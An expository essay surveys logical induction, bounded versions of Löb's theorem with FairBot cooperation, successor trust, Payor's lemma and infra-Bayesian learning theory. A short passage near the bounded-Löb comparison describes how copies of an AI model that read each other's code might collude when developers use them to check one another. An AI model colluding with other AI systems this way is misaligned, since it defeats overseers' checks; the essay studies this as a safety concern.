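The ideal observer in the triangle experiments needs only a few multiplications to update its beliefs after each letter. With richer hypotheses, working out what each one predicts can take more computation than any reasoner has. Standard probability theory doesn't account for limits on computation, and neither does the branch of logic that studies what formal systems can prove. Researchers have extended both to reasoners with limited computation and have proved theorems in each extension.

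### Betting odds and sure losses

Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because anyone who violates those laws is open to a Dutch book. Money-pump arguments apply similar reasoning to preferences.

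The argument is too demanding when the bets are about mathematics. The skeptic who gave Euler's π²/6 only a 10% chance of being correct would sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A buyer with a proof would be certain to gain 90 cents. To be safe from every such bet, the skeptic would have to know all the logical consequences of the axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

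Anyone can lose money to a person who knows more, so a Dutch book is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows just as much as the bettor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that this condition becomes unclear in mathematics, because two people may know the same axioms, but the consequences can take anywhere from a minute to centuries to work out. The critical step is therefore the demand that no Dutch book exist at all, however hard it is to find. This can be repaired by ruling out only the Dutch books that an efficient program could find.

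### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI describe a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Every statement in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for each statement, and a price of 30 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 30% likely to be true. A slow theorem-proving program adds to a list of proved statements over time.

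A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must run in polynomial time, so it may take n³ steps on day n but not 2ⁿ. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it can't buy 100 shares at every price below 50 cents and none at 50.

Many statements stay unproved for a long time, so shares that have not paid out still need a value. The rule is to value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit under all of these assignments, while its possible gains have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

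Suppose shares in a statement and in its negation cost 40 cents each. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them must be worth $1, so the trader gains 20 cents without risk. If the market kept making such mistakes forever, the gains would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore stop making them eventually, but it can make any finite number first.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

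Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders. For each trader and each whole number of dollars, it makes a copy that cannot risk losing more than that amount. It then merges the copies into one large trader, giving the kth trader on the list a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ so that the combined losses stay finite.

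Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. With a single statement, if the trader would buy at a price of $0 and sell at $1, then at some price in between it does neither, because its orders change continuously with the price. If the trader would buy even at $1, the algorithm sets the price to $1, and the share can never be worth more than the trader paid. If the trader would sell even at $0, the algorithm sets the price to $0. For many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

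A computer can only approximate these prices, so the large trader may gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all days. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its capped copies could too, and the large trader's gains would have no limit. Since those gains can't exceed $1, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices depend on the orders. Fixed points are a common way to resolve this kind of circular dependence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses one to construct a predictor that consults an oracle whose answers depend on that predictor.

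### What the prices come to reflect

Most properties of logical inductors follow from one argument, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states briefly. If an efficient program can detect a pattern in logic and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to make money. So the prices must come to reflect it.

For example, suppose a program provably outputs only even numbers. For large n, the claim that its nth output is even will have a price close to $1 by day n, even if running the program that far would take much longer. The claim that the nth digit of π is a 7 will have a price near 10 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling a share for every digit.

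A logical inductor also sets prices for statements about its own prices. One example is the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true, so the share is worth $1 and the price is too low. Otherwise the statement is false and the price is too high. The price approaches 50 cents, getting so close that no trader can profit from knowing which side it is on.

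This removes the conflict between the laws of probability and the way mathematicians weigh conjectures. The skeptic of 1735 no longer counts as irrational for doubting a true formula. But the theory doesn't determine how much a numerical match should have raised anyone's confidence in Euler's formula, or how much Deligne's theorem should have raised it in the Riemann hypothesis. Its guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days, even if the first billion days of prices are replaced with random numbers.

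### Too slow, and silent about decisions

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The 100th trader on the list has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it must win a great many bets before it moves the prices much. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they list the lack of a decision theory as a separate drawback.

An agent that chooses by expected utility has to predict what would happen if it took each of its options, including those it will reject. If these predictions come from a market, traders can bet on what will happen if the agent takes a certain action, but the bet is void if the agent does something else. Traders therefore lose no money on bad predictions about actions the agent never takes, so nothing corrects those predictions.

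Demski has tried to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw any evidence. Suppose someone who can predict your choices flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10, but an updateless agent still pays because committing before the flip to pay is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average.

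This requires sensible beliefs at the start, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues report that Martín Soto and Demski specified a version in 2023 by adding further conditions, but that it was "not a very good one". By 2026, Demski had given these questions lower priority, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training program MATS.

### Löb's theorem and programs that read each other

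The second extension starts from Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for "φ is provable" in some formal system strong enough for arithmetic. The theorem is that if the system proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), it also proves φ.

A consistent system can't prove that it never proves a falsehood, because if it proved □φ → φ when φ is 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1. This is surprising, since □φ → φ seems harmless for any φ.

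The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". The code numbers for statements make this kind of self-reference possible. The system then reasons as follows:

1. If ψ is provable, then so is "if ψ is provable, then φ".
2. If ψ is provable, then "ψ is provable" is itself provable, since the system can check the proof.
3. Combining these, if ψ is provable, then φ is provable.
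4. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if ψ is provable, then φ.
5. This is exactly what ψ says, so the system has now proved ψ. Hence ψ is provable, and φ follows by step 4.

The application to agents concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this changes when the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gets 2 against a copy, and nobody can gain by playing something else against it. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

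*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a less fragile arrangement. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. To see why, let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ is provable (written □φ), both programs find a proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it then proves φ, and both programs cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

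### Counting the symbols in a proof

Nobody could run these FairBots, because against a program that always defects, FairBot would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist and never defect. Barasz and colleagues avoided the problem by treating their agents as logical formulas, which have a truth value whether or not anyone can compute it, but a working program has to stop searching at some point.

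In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers a FairBot that looks only at proofs of at most k symbols. Löb's argument may then fail at step 3, which combines a proof of ψ and a proof that ψ is provable into a proof of φ. The combined proof may be longer than k symbols, and the assumption used in step 4 covers only proofs within the limit.

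Critch fixes this by tracking the length of every proof. The argument that two FairBots cooperate is the same for every k, so we can write it once in general form and fill in k. Writing k takes as many symbols as it has digits, so the length of the argument grows very slowly as k increases, while the limit grows as fast as k.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general argument takes 10,000 symbols plus the binary digits of k, and that proving that a proof exists takes 100 times as many symbols as the proof itself. If k is 2 million, which has 21 binary digits, ψ has a proof of 10,021 symbols. Proving that ψ is provable takes about a million more, and combining the pieces brings the total to about 1.02 million. This is within the limit, so Löb's argument works and both programs cooperate. If k is 1 million, the total is still about 1.02 million, which is too long, so the argument doesn't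 show what the programs do. If k is only 10, no useful proof is short enough and both programs defect.

Critch proves that two such programs always cooperate once their limits exceed some threshold, even if their code and limits differ. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do, and all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. He had looked for the theorem partly because Paul Christiano, one of FairBot's inventors, believed that something like it should be true. Here, an analogy with the unlimited theory was a good reason to start work.

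Critch's proof relied on assumptions about how efficiently a formal system can check its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that replaces these assumptions with theorems about a specific system. Claude models wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines in two months. The proof shows that a threshold for k exists but does not compute it, and nobody knows whether k has to be in the thousands or far beyond what any computer could search. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two particular programs.

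### Where a limit on proofs changes the answer

Critch expected that perhaps all the theorems about unlimited provability would have bounded versions. Duclaux and colleagues have results that bear on this, including one that settles a case Critch and two coauthors left open in 2022. In that case, FairBot meets CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into CupodBot and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

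Other cases depend on an unsolved problem. One example is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot because this search fails. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that the search fails. Proving that FairBot and CupodBot have different code is easy, but FairBot must also rule out a proof that they are the same, and an inconsistent system would have one. So FairBot must show that no proof of about k symbols in the system leads to a contradiction, and nobody knows whether this can be proved in about k symbols.

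Barasz and colleagues met the same difficulty without limits on computation, and dealt with it by letting one of their programs use stronger axioms for that check. When computation is limited, the only alternative is to raise the limit. A logical inductor, by contrast, becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from its axioms, without waiting for a proof of this. This makes replacing proof with probability attractive.

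### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for agents that want to build or become other agents. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs the general principle that whatever their shared proof system proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one that was weaker still. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

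People are still working on the proof-based version. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor describes a program that accepts provably safe successors but can't prove itself safe, and a small change that restores its trust in itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a related limit on how well an agent can verify proposed changes to itself.

The obstacle disappears if the agent needs only high confidence. Here □φ means "I give φ a probability above 90%". If I give rain a 10% chance, I can be sure that "if I give rain more than 90%, it will rain", because I don't give rain more than 90%. I still don't expect rain, so Löb's theorem fails for this kind of belief. Demski and colleagues credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and prove some first results about when an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself.

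Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses all its actions in advance. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification. But such an agent never has to trust a later self's judgment. A more interesting theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This theorem assumes that the agent expects its later choices to be as good as the best available ones, and that each self-modification changes only one later choice. Demski and colleagues compare the first assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

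In the January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The second paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the first had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always worked. Demski's current project returns to logical induction. According to MATS, one inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs, but a different inductor may have started with very different beliefs.

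### From proof to probability

Armstrong's observation helps with trust but hurts cooperation, because the FairBots depend on Löb's theorem. Payor found a similar lemma that may survive the change. It says that if the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof has six short steps:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x" is true.
2. So if x is provable, this conditional is provable too.
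3. By assumption, if the conditional is provable, then x.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x.
5. Step 4 is the conditional itself, so the conditional is provable.
6. By step 3, x.

This needs no self-referential sentence, and the system never has to check its own proofs. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applied the lemma to groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let each member cooperate if it can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x". Then everyone cooperates if the conditional is provable. This is the lemma's hypothesis, so it follows from the lemma that everyone cooperates. Critch's proof takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

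The difference matters more when □ stands for a probability above 90%. Step 3 of Löb's proof combines separate beliefs, which can lower confidence in the conclusion. Someone who gives 91% to A and 91% to "if A, then B" may give B as little as 82%. Payor's proof never combines two uncertain beliefs. Its second step uses only the fact that x can't be more probable than something it logically implies. Demski suggested a probabilistic version in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) and asked readers to check whether it was too good to be true. Later that year, Yudhister Kumar derived one for a particular probabilistic logic in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, but has since called the post's framing "somewhat confused".

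Proving a lemma doesn't guarantee that agents can use it. Critch's rule applies to a known game in which everyone already agrees what counts as cooperating. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski tries to turn the rule into a general way of making decisions but can't yet find one for the probabilistic case. As of May 2026, the reference page *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic use as something that might work.

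Critch's rule also becomes exploitable if one replaces proof with probability. Suppose one member of the group always defects. Then x is false, and a sound system can't prove it. By Löb's theorem the system can't prove the conditional either, so the other members defect. Löb's theorem, which seemed to be the obstacle, therefore also protects the proof-based agents from exploitation. A probabilistic member gives x a chance near zero and knows that it does. It is therefore sure that "if x is probable, then x" is true, as in the example about rain, and it cooperates with the defector. Requiring x itself to be probable would prevent this, but the lemma would then no longer apply, and a group that expected defection could go on defecting forever.

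### How the two programs do on the six questions

| Question | Logical induction | Bounded Löb |
|---|---|---|
| Source proof understood | yes | yes |
| Critical step named | yes, by 1950 | yes |
| Results already checked | conditions that others had proposed for good reasoning | cooperation theorem, in Lean |
| New results from repairs | beliefs about one's own beliefs without paradox | cooperation between programs with different code and limits |
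| Problem came first | yes | yes |
| Bridge to AI systems | none yet | none yet |

Both did well as mathematics. Each kept a recognizable part of the source argument and solved a problem people already had. The probabilistic version of Payor's lemma does much worse, because no one has turned its hoped-for use in decisions into a precise statement that could be proved.

The best argument for using logical induction in alignment is that AI systems, like people, change their minds by thinking longer, and ordinary Bayesian theory can't describe this. To explain when to trust such a system, we need some model of it, and logical induction is a natural choice. The main problem is that any finite record of beliefs fits some logical inductor, so no experiment could show that a language model isn't one. A version with guarantees for finite times would be testable. Researchers could ask a language model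 for its probabilities on thousands of unproved statements and check whether a simple betting rule makes money against it, and whether the rule makes less when the model thinks for longer.

Bounded Löb is more directly connected to AI, because AI systems really are programs, and copies of one model may one day read each other's code. Such agents might make agreements that people can't, or collude when developers use them to check one another. Löb's theorem shows that agents could cooperate in a single encounter without a shared history or identical code, so a developer can't rule out collusion just because the agents meet only once.

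But today's models don't choose actions by searching for formal proofs, and nobody can prove much about how a large neural network will behave. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also fragile. Demski notes that it can depend on exactly which axioms each agent uses, even when each is confident that both sets are sound.

Programs can also cooperate in simpler ways that need no theorem about provability. Levine describes programs that usually run their opponent's code and respond to the result, but occasionally act without running it. If each program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. People worried about collusion should probably look for something like this first.

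## Extending Bayesian learning to a world too complex to model

A Bayesian agent learns well as long as the truth is among its hypotheses. The agent's probability for any sequence of events is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent gives any sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. A factor of 1,000 is about ten halvings, so however many predictions the agent makes, its total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by no more than ten coin flips' worth. This guarantee disappears if the true hypothesis has a prior probability of zero.

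In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this assumption is unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because describing the world exactly would take far more computation than they have.

The failure can be severe. Suppose an agent wins a dollar whenever the side of a coin it shows matches the side its opponent shows. Each of its hypotheses is that the opponent shows heads with some fixed probability, so each round it picks the side the opponent has shown more often. The opponent has a bigger computer, so it can predict the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent's program, and it shows the other side. The agent loses every round, though it would have won about half of them by tossing its coin. It also keeps expecting to win about half the time,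 because the opponent has shown heads in about half the rounds.

Vinayak Pathak accepts that a learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but doubts that learning always requires an exact simulation. An approximate model is often good enough, and theorems for this case add a term to the agent's losses for the error of its best model. Appel and Kosoy object that these theorems typically need a model that is fairly accurate everywhere, while real approximations are accurate only within a certain range. For example, a good model of driving on dry roads may be useless on ice.

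### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel first set out their alternative, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

| Bayesian theory | Infra-Bayesian theory |
|---|---|
| a probability distribution | a convex set of distributions |
| expected value | the lowest expected value in the set |
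| Bayes' rule | an update that keeps plans consistent over time |
| the true hypothesis matches the world exactly | the world always stays within the limits set by a true hypothesis |

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent values a bet that pays 1 on red at 0.3, the lowest expected value in that range, so it would rather have a sure 0.4. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of 0.5 would take the bet.

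A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Requiring convexity doesn't change the agent's choices. If the chance of red could only be 0.3 or 0.7, the worst case for any bet would be the same as for the whole interval between them, because an average of two values is never below both.

The agent also values a bet on black at 0.3. But if it can toss a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, it wins with probability 0.5 whatever is in the urn, so it prefers this to the sure 0.4. Randomizing never gives a Bayesian a higher expected value than the best single choice, but it can help an infra-Bayesian agent. In the matching game, an agent that has no idea what its opponent will do values choosing either side of the coin at 0 and tossing the coin at 50 cents.

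Economists and statisticians had used such sets long before, partly to describe how people behave. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) recounts the best-known example, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on either color more if the ball comes from the first urn. No prior explains this, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on the second urn must add up to $100, just as they do for the first. An interval of probabilities around 0.5 explains it, but doesn't show that people are right to choose this way.

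### Updating without abandoning a plan

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set, which seems like the natural way to update, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 1. If not, the agent guesses red or black and gets 1 if the guess is right.

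Before the draw, planning to guess black is better. That plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, and 60 of the 90 balls are, so its value is 2/3. Planning to guess red wins if the ball is red or yellow. There are 30 red balls and there may be no yellow ones, so that plan's value is 1/3.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The urn might contain no black balls, so the worst-case chance of black is 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. An agent that has updated each distribution separately therefore switches to red, even though its original plan already accounted for this observation.

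The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping, alongside each distribution, the reward the agent would have received if the evidence had been different. An urn with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, so it would already have given the agent 2/3 on average. When the agent counts this reward, guessing black is worth 2/3 whatever the mixture, so it sticks to its plan. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) notes that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule.

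The same bookkeeping helps with the updateless agent's problem, where a predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives $100 on tails if it expects that the agent would pay on heads. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the predictor's guess unconstrained but give the agent an infinite reward if it ever proves the guess wrong. The worst case is then always a correct guess, which is worth $45 on average to an agent that plans to pay and $0 to one that plans to refuse. So the agent plans to pay, and it still pays after seeing heads because it still counts the value of the tails branch. Kosoy does not see how other approaches to unrealizable worlds could reproduce this result.

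### Regret

Regret measures how much an agent loses by having to learn. In the simplest setting, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. Its regret is what it would expect to earn by always playing the best machine, minus what it actually expects to earn. If the best machine pays 0.6 on average and the agent expects to earn 570 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 30.

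A standard method scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus, which is smaller for machines the agent has tried more often. The agent plays the machine with the highest score. Either that machine is good, or the agent soon finds out that it isn't. With k machines and N rounds, regret grows roughly as √(kN), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. If regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, the average loss is 0.001 per round, and that average keeps shrinking as the agent plays more rounds.

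In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a set of distributions, and the one that applies may change every round, even in response to what the agent has done. Regret is the most the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets, minus the least its method will earn on average.

Kosoy illustrates this with a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential neighborhood to the beach and another to a cinema. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, which the city doesn't know, but their choice between beach and cinema varies unpredictably with the weather, the films and the traffic lights themselves. A theory that assumes a fixed distribution for each setting doesn't fit. The usual theory of adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms doesn't fit either, because it assumes that rewards depend on the settings in a regular way. In Kosoy's model,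 the city can learn the average number of trips and find the settings that work best for the worst split between the two roads.

Kosoy proves that regret grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, under four assumptions:

- Whether a distribution belongs to an arm's set depends only on its average outcome.
- The allowed averages obey exact equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 500", with no further inequalities.
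- The reward changes gradually with the outcome, and an average of two outcomes never earns more than the average of their rewards.
- A fixed, finite list of unknown numbers determines all the sets, through equations that are linear in those numbers.

The method is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature does within it. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, then plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the results rule out more hypotheses.

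The classical theory stops carrying over without the assumption about equations. Kosoy shows that if inequalities replace the equations, regret can grow at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the number of dimensions in the problem. For D = 21 this is N^0.9. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √N. The theorem doesn't even cover an agent that has to learn the urn's limits of 0.3 and 0.7 by watching which color comes up, because those limits are inequalities.

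### A betting market for constraints

Appel and Kosoy start from a more general classical theory. In *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023) measure how hard a decision problem is by looking at the hypotheses that an agent would struggle to tell apart from its current estimate. If the agent can choose its actions so that its regret is low under all these hypotheses, it either does well or learns something.

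When hypotheses are sets of distributions, the difficulty of telling them apart is asymmetric. An urn whose chance of red may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 can behave exactly like one limited to 0.4 to 0.6, but not the other way round. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace the usual distance between hypotheses with an asymmetric one.

A second problem is that an estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. If the arm actually pays 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is always consistent with the hypothesis but always too high. This can't happen in the classical theory, because a hypothesis there specifies the average exactly.

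Appel and Kosoy solve this with a prediction market, an idea they took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds violate it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits if the odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than that total, so both kinds of error must stay limited. For a finite list of hypotheses, the bound on violations grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, nearly as in Bayesian updating.

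The next table compares the resulting bounds with the classical ones, leaving out logarithms and some other factors. N is the number of episodes in an episodic task, where the agent restarts after a fixed number of steps.

| Setting | Classical regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits, D unknown numbers | D√N | D²√N in 2024, D√N in 2025 |
| Linear bandits with a clear gap between good and bad arms | D²/gap | D⁴/gap |
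| Episodic tasks, S states and A actions | √(SAN) | √(S³AN) |

The bandit bounds also depend on two geometric quantities that the classical theory doesn't need. One is the angle at which the set of allowed averages meets the boundary of the set of possible averages. When this angle is shallow, a small error in estimating the allowed set moves its worst point a long way. Kosoy proves that some dependence on both quantities is unavoidable.

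The result for episodic tasks covers cases like a robot that can predict how furniture moves but not what people will do. An earlier bound for the same kind of problem grew as N^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, while √N is 1,000. The earlier bound didn't assume a limit on the total reward per episode, but this difference doesn't affect the exponent of N.

The algorithms behind the 2025 bounds may need an impractical amount of computation. This is awkward, since the problem arose from agents' limited computing power. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √N for the episodic tasks. That question is precise enough to give to an AI system that proves theorems.

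Kosoy has also proposed "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may answer with several labels. The answer counts as correct if it includes the right label and none that the learner could have ruled out.

### Why Kosoy thinks alignment needs this

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy gives several reasons for it besides the comparison with complexity theory she made in the debate about rationality.

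One develops her comparison with cryptography. Once a protocol is proved secure, whether to trust it depends only on whether the proof's assumptions hold. A proof that an AI design is aligned would be valuable in the same way. However, cryptographers have spent decades attacking assumptions such as that large numbers are hard to factor, and no assumption about human values has survived comparable attacks.

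The comparison with statistical learning theory is closer. That theory shows how much data an algorithm needs before it performs well in any environment of a given kind. If an AI system has to learn what people value, its designers need to know whether it can do so from a realistic amount of data. A Bayesian agent does well on average over its prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well in the actual world. Kosoy points out that evolution selected people for gathering berries and avoiding lions, yet they can also write software, which hints that intelligent agents have a more general guarantee.

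Something can be simple to describe but hard to learn, as Kosoy shows with a password game. An agent gets a reward only after typing the full correct sequence of 0s and 1s. A 20-digit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but the agent may have to try about a million possibilities to find it. A useful bound must therefore depend on more than the length of the description and the time needed to get from one state to another.

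Kosoy also argues that every fundamental question about agents matters for alignment. An AI system that lacks some aspect of intelligent agency probably can't protect humanity, and one that has an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned. This argument would justify working on almost any question about agents, so it doesn't help choose between them. The argument also assumes that a system can't be safe unless people fully understand it, though engineers rely on many materials whose behavior they have measured but can't derive.

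### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that takes every possibility seriously may do nothing useful. For example, if its set of distributions includes some in which crossing the road is always fatal, it never crosses the road.

Appel and Kosoy have a good reply for agents that can learn. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret earns about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the chance of red stays between 0.5 and 0.7. The hypotheses "0.3 to 0.7" and "0.5 to 0.7" are both true, and an agent with low regret against the second must eventually do about as well as someone who values the bet at 0.5. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about possibilities that all of its true hypotheses allow.

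Work on adversarial environments often uses a more ambitious standard, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. But Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, for some tasks of the kind they study, regret by this standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Kosoy compares the infra-Bayesian compromise to semirandom models in complexity theory, where chance determines part of a problem and an adversary controls the rest within limits. The compromise is reasonable, but its value depends on having hypotheses that are wide enough to be true but still narrow enough to be useful, and the theorems take the list of hypotheses as given.

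Irreversible mistakes are a harder problem. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per round forever and the right door leads to nothing. In another, the doors are swapped. No method has low regret in both worlds. The bounds above avoid this problem because the agent faces the same set of possibilities every round, or starts again every episode, so no mistake reduces what it can guarantee later. But the main fear about advanced AI is that it will make mistakes nobody can undo. Kosoy lists such "traps" as an open problem and suggests, among other things, starting with actions known to be safe and using them to discover others. This helps only if the safe actions reveal enough about the dangerous ones.

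### The physicalist version

AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how briefly it describes the agent's own observations. Scientists judge simplicity differently, since the equations of physics are simple but equations for the colored dots on someone's retina would be extremely complicated. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead describes the universe from the outside, as Kosoy explains in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent has beliefs about which computations the universe is running, including the agent's own, and its goals can refer to these computations.

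In its original form, physicalism has a troubling property called monotonicity, which means that an agent can prefer that more computations run but never that fewer do. If a computation amounts to a person suffering, the agent can't prefer a universe without it, all else being equal. Most people would reject this immediately. A defender can reply that monotonicity comes from the way the theory constructs beliefs, so a different construction might avoid it. But until one does, monotonicity is a serious problem for Kosoy's proposed alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, which relies on physicalism to identify a user's values and act on them. The original theory can't correctly represent a user whose values include preventing suffering. The regret bounds don't depend on physicalism, so the objection doesn't affect them.

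### The distance to neural networks

None of these algorithms resembles the training of a neural network. Kosoy thinks networks such as transformers may already be learning with something like the prior she is looking for, one that favors simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and doesn't need too much computation. If so, studying them would be another way to find it. She gives this low priority because many other people work on deep learning and a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone can make it safe.

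*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues more broadly that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and aims for explaining deep learning, and recommends building on singular learning theory instead. Infra-Bayesianism changes one of those assumptions, realizability, but keeps most of the rest of the framework, including worst-case bounds over a whole class of hypotheses. A network may learn much faster than these bounds imply, because the tasks people give it are not the worst ones in the class.

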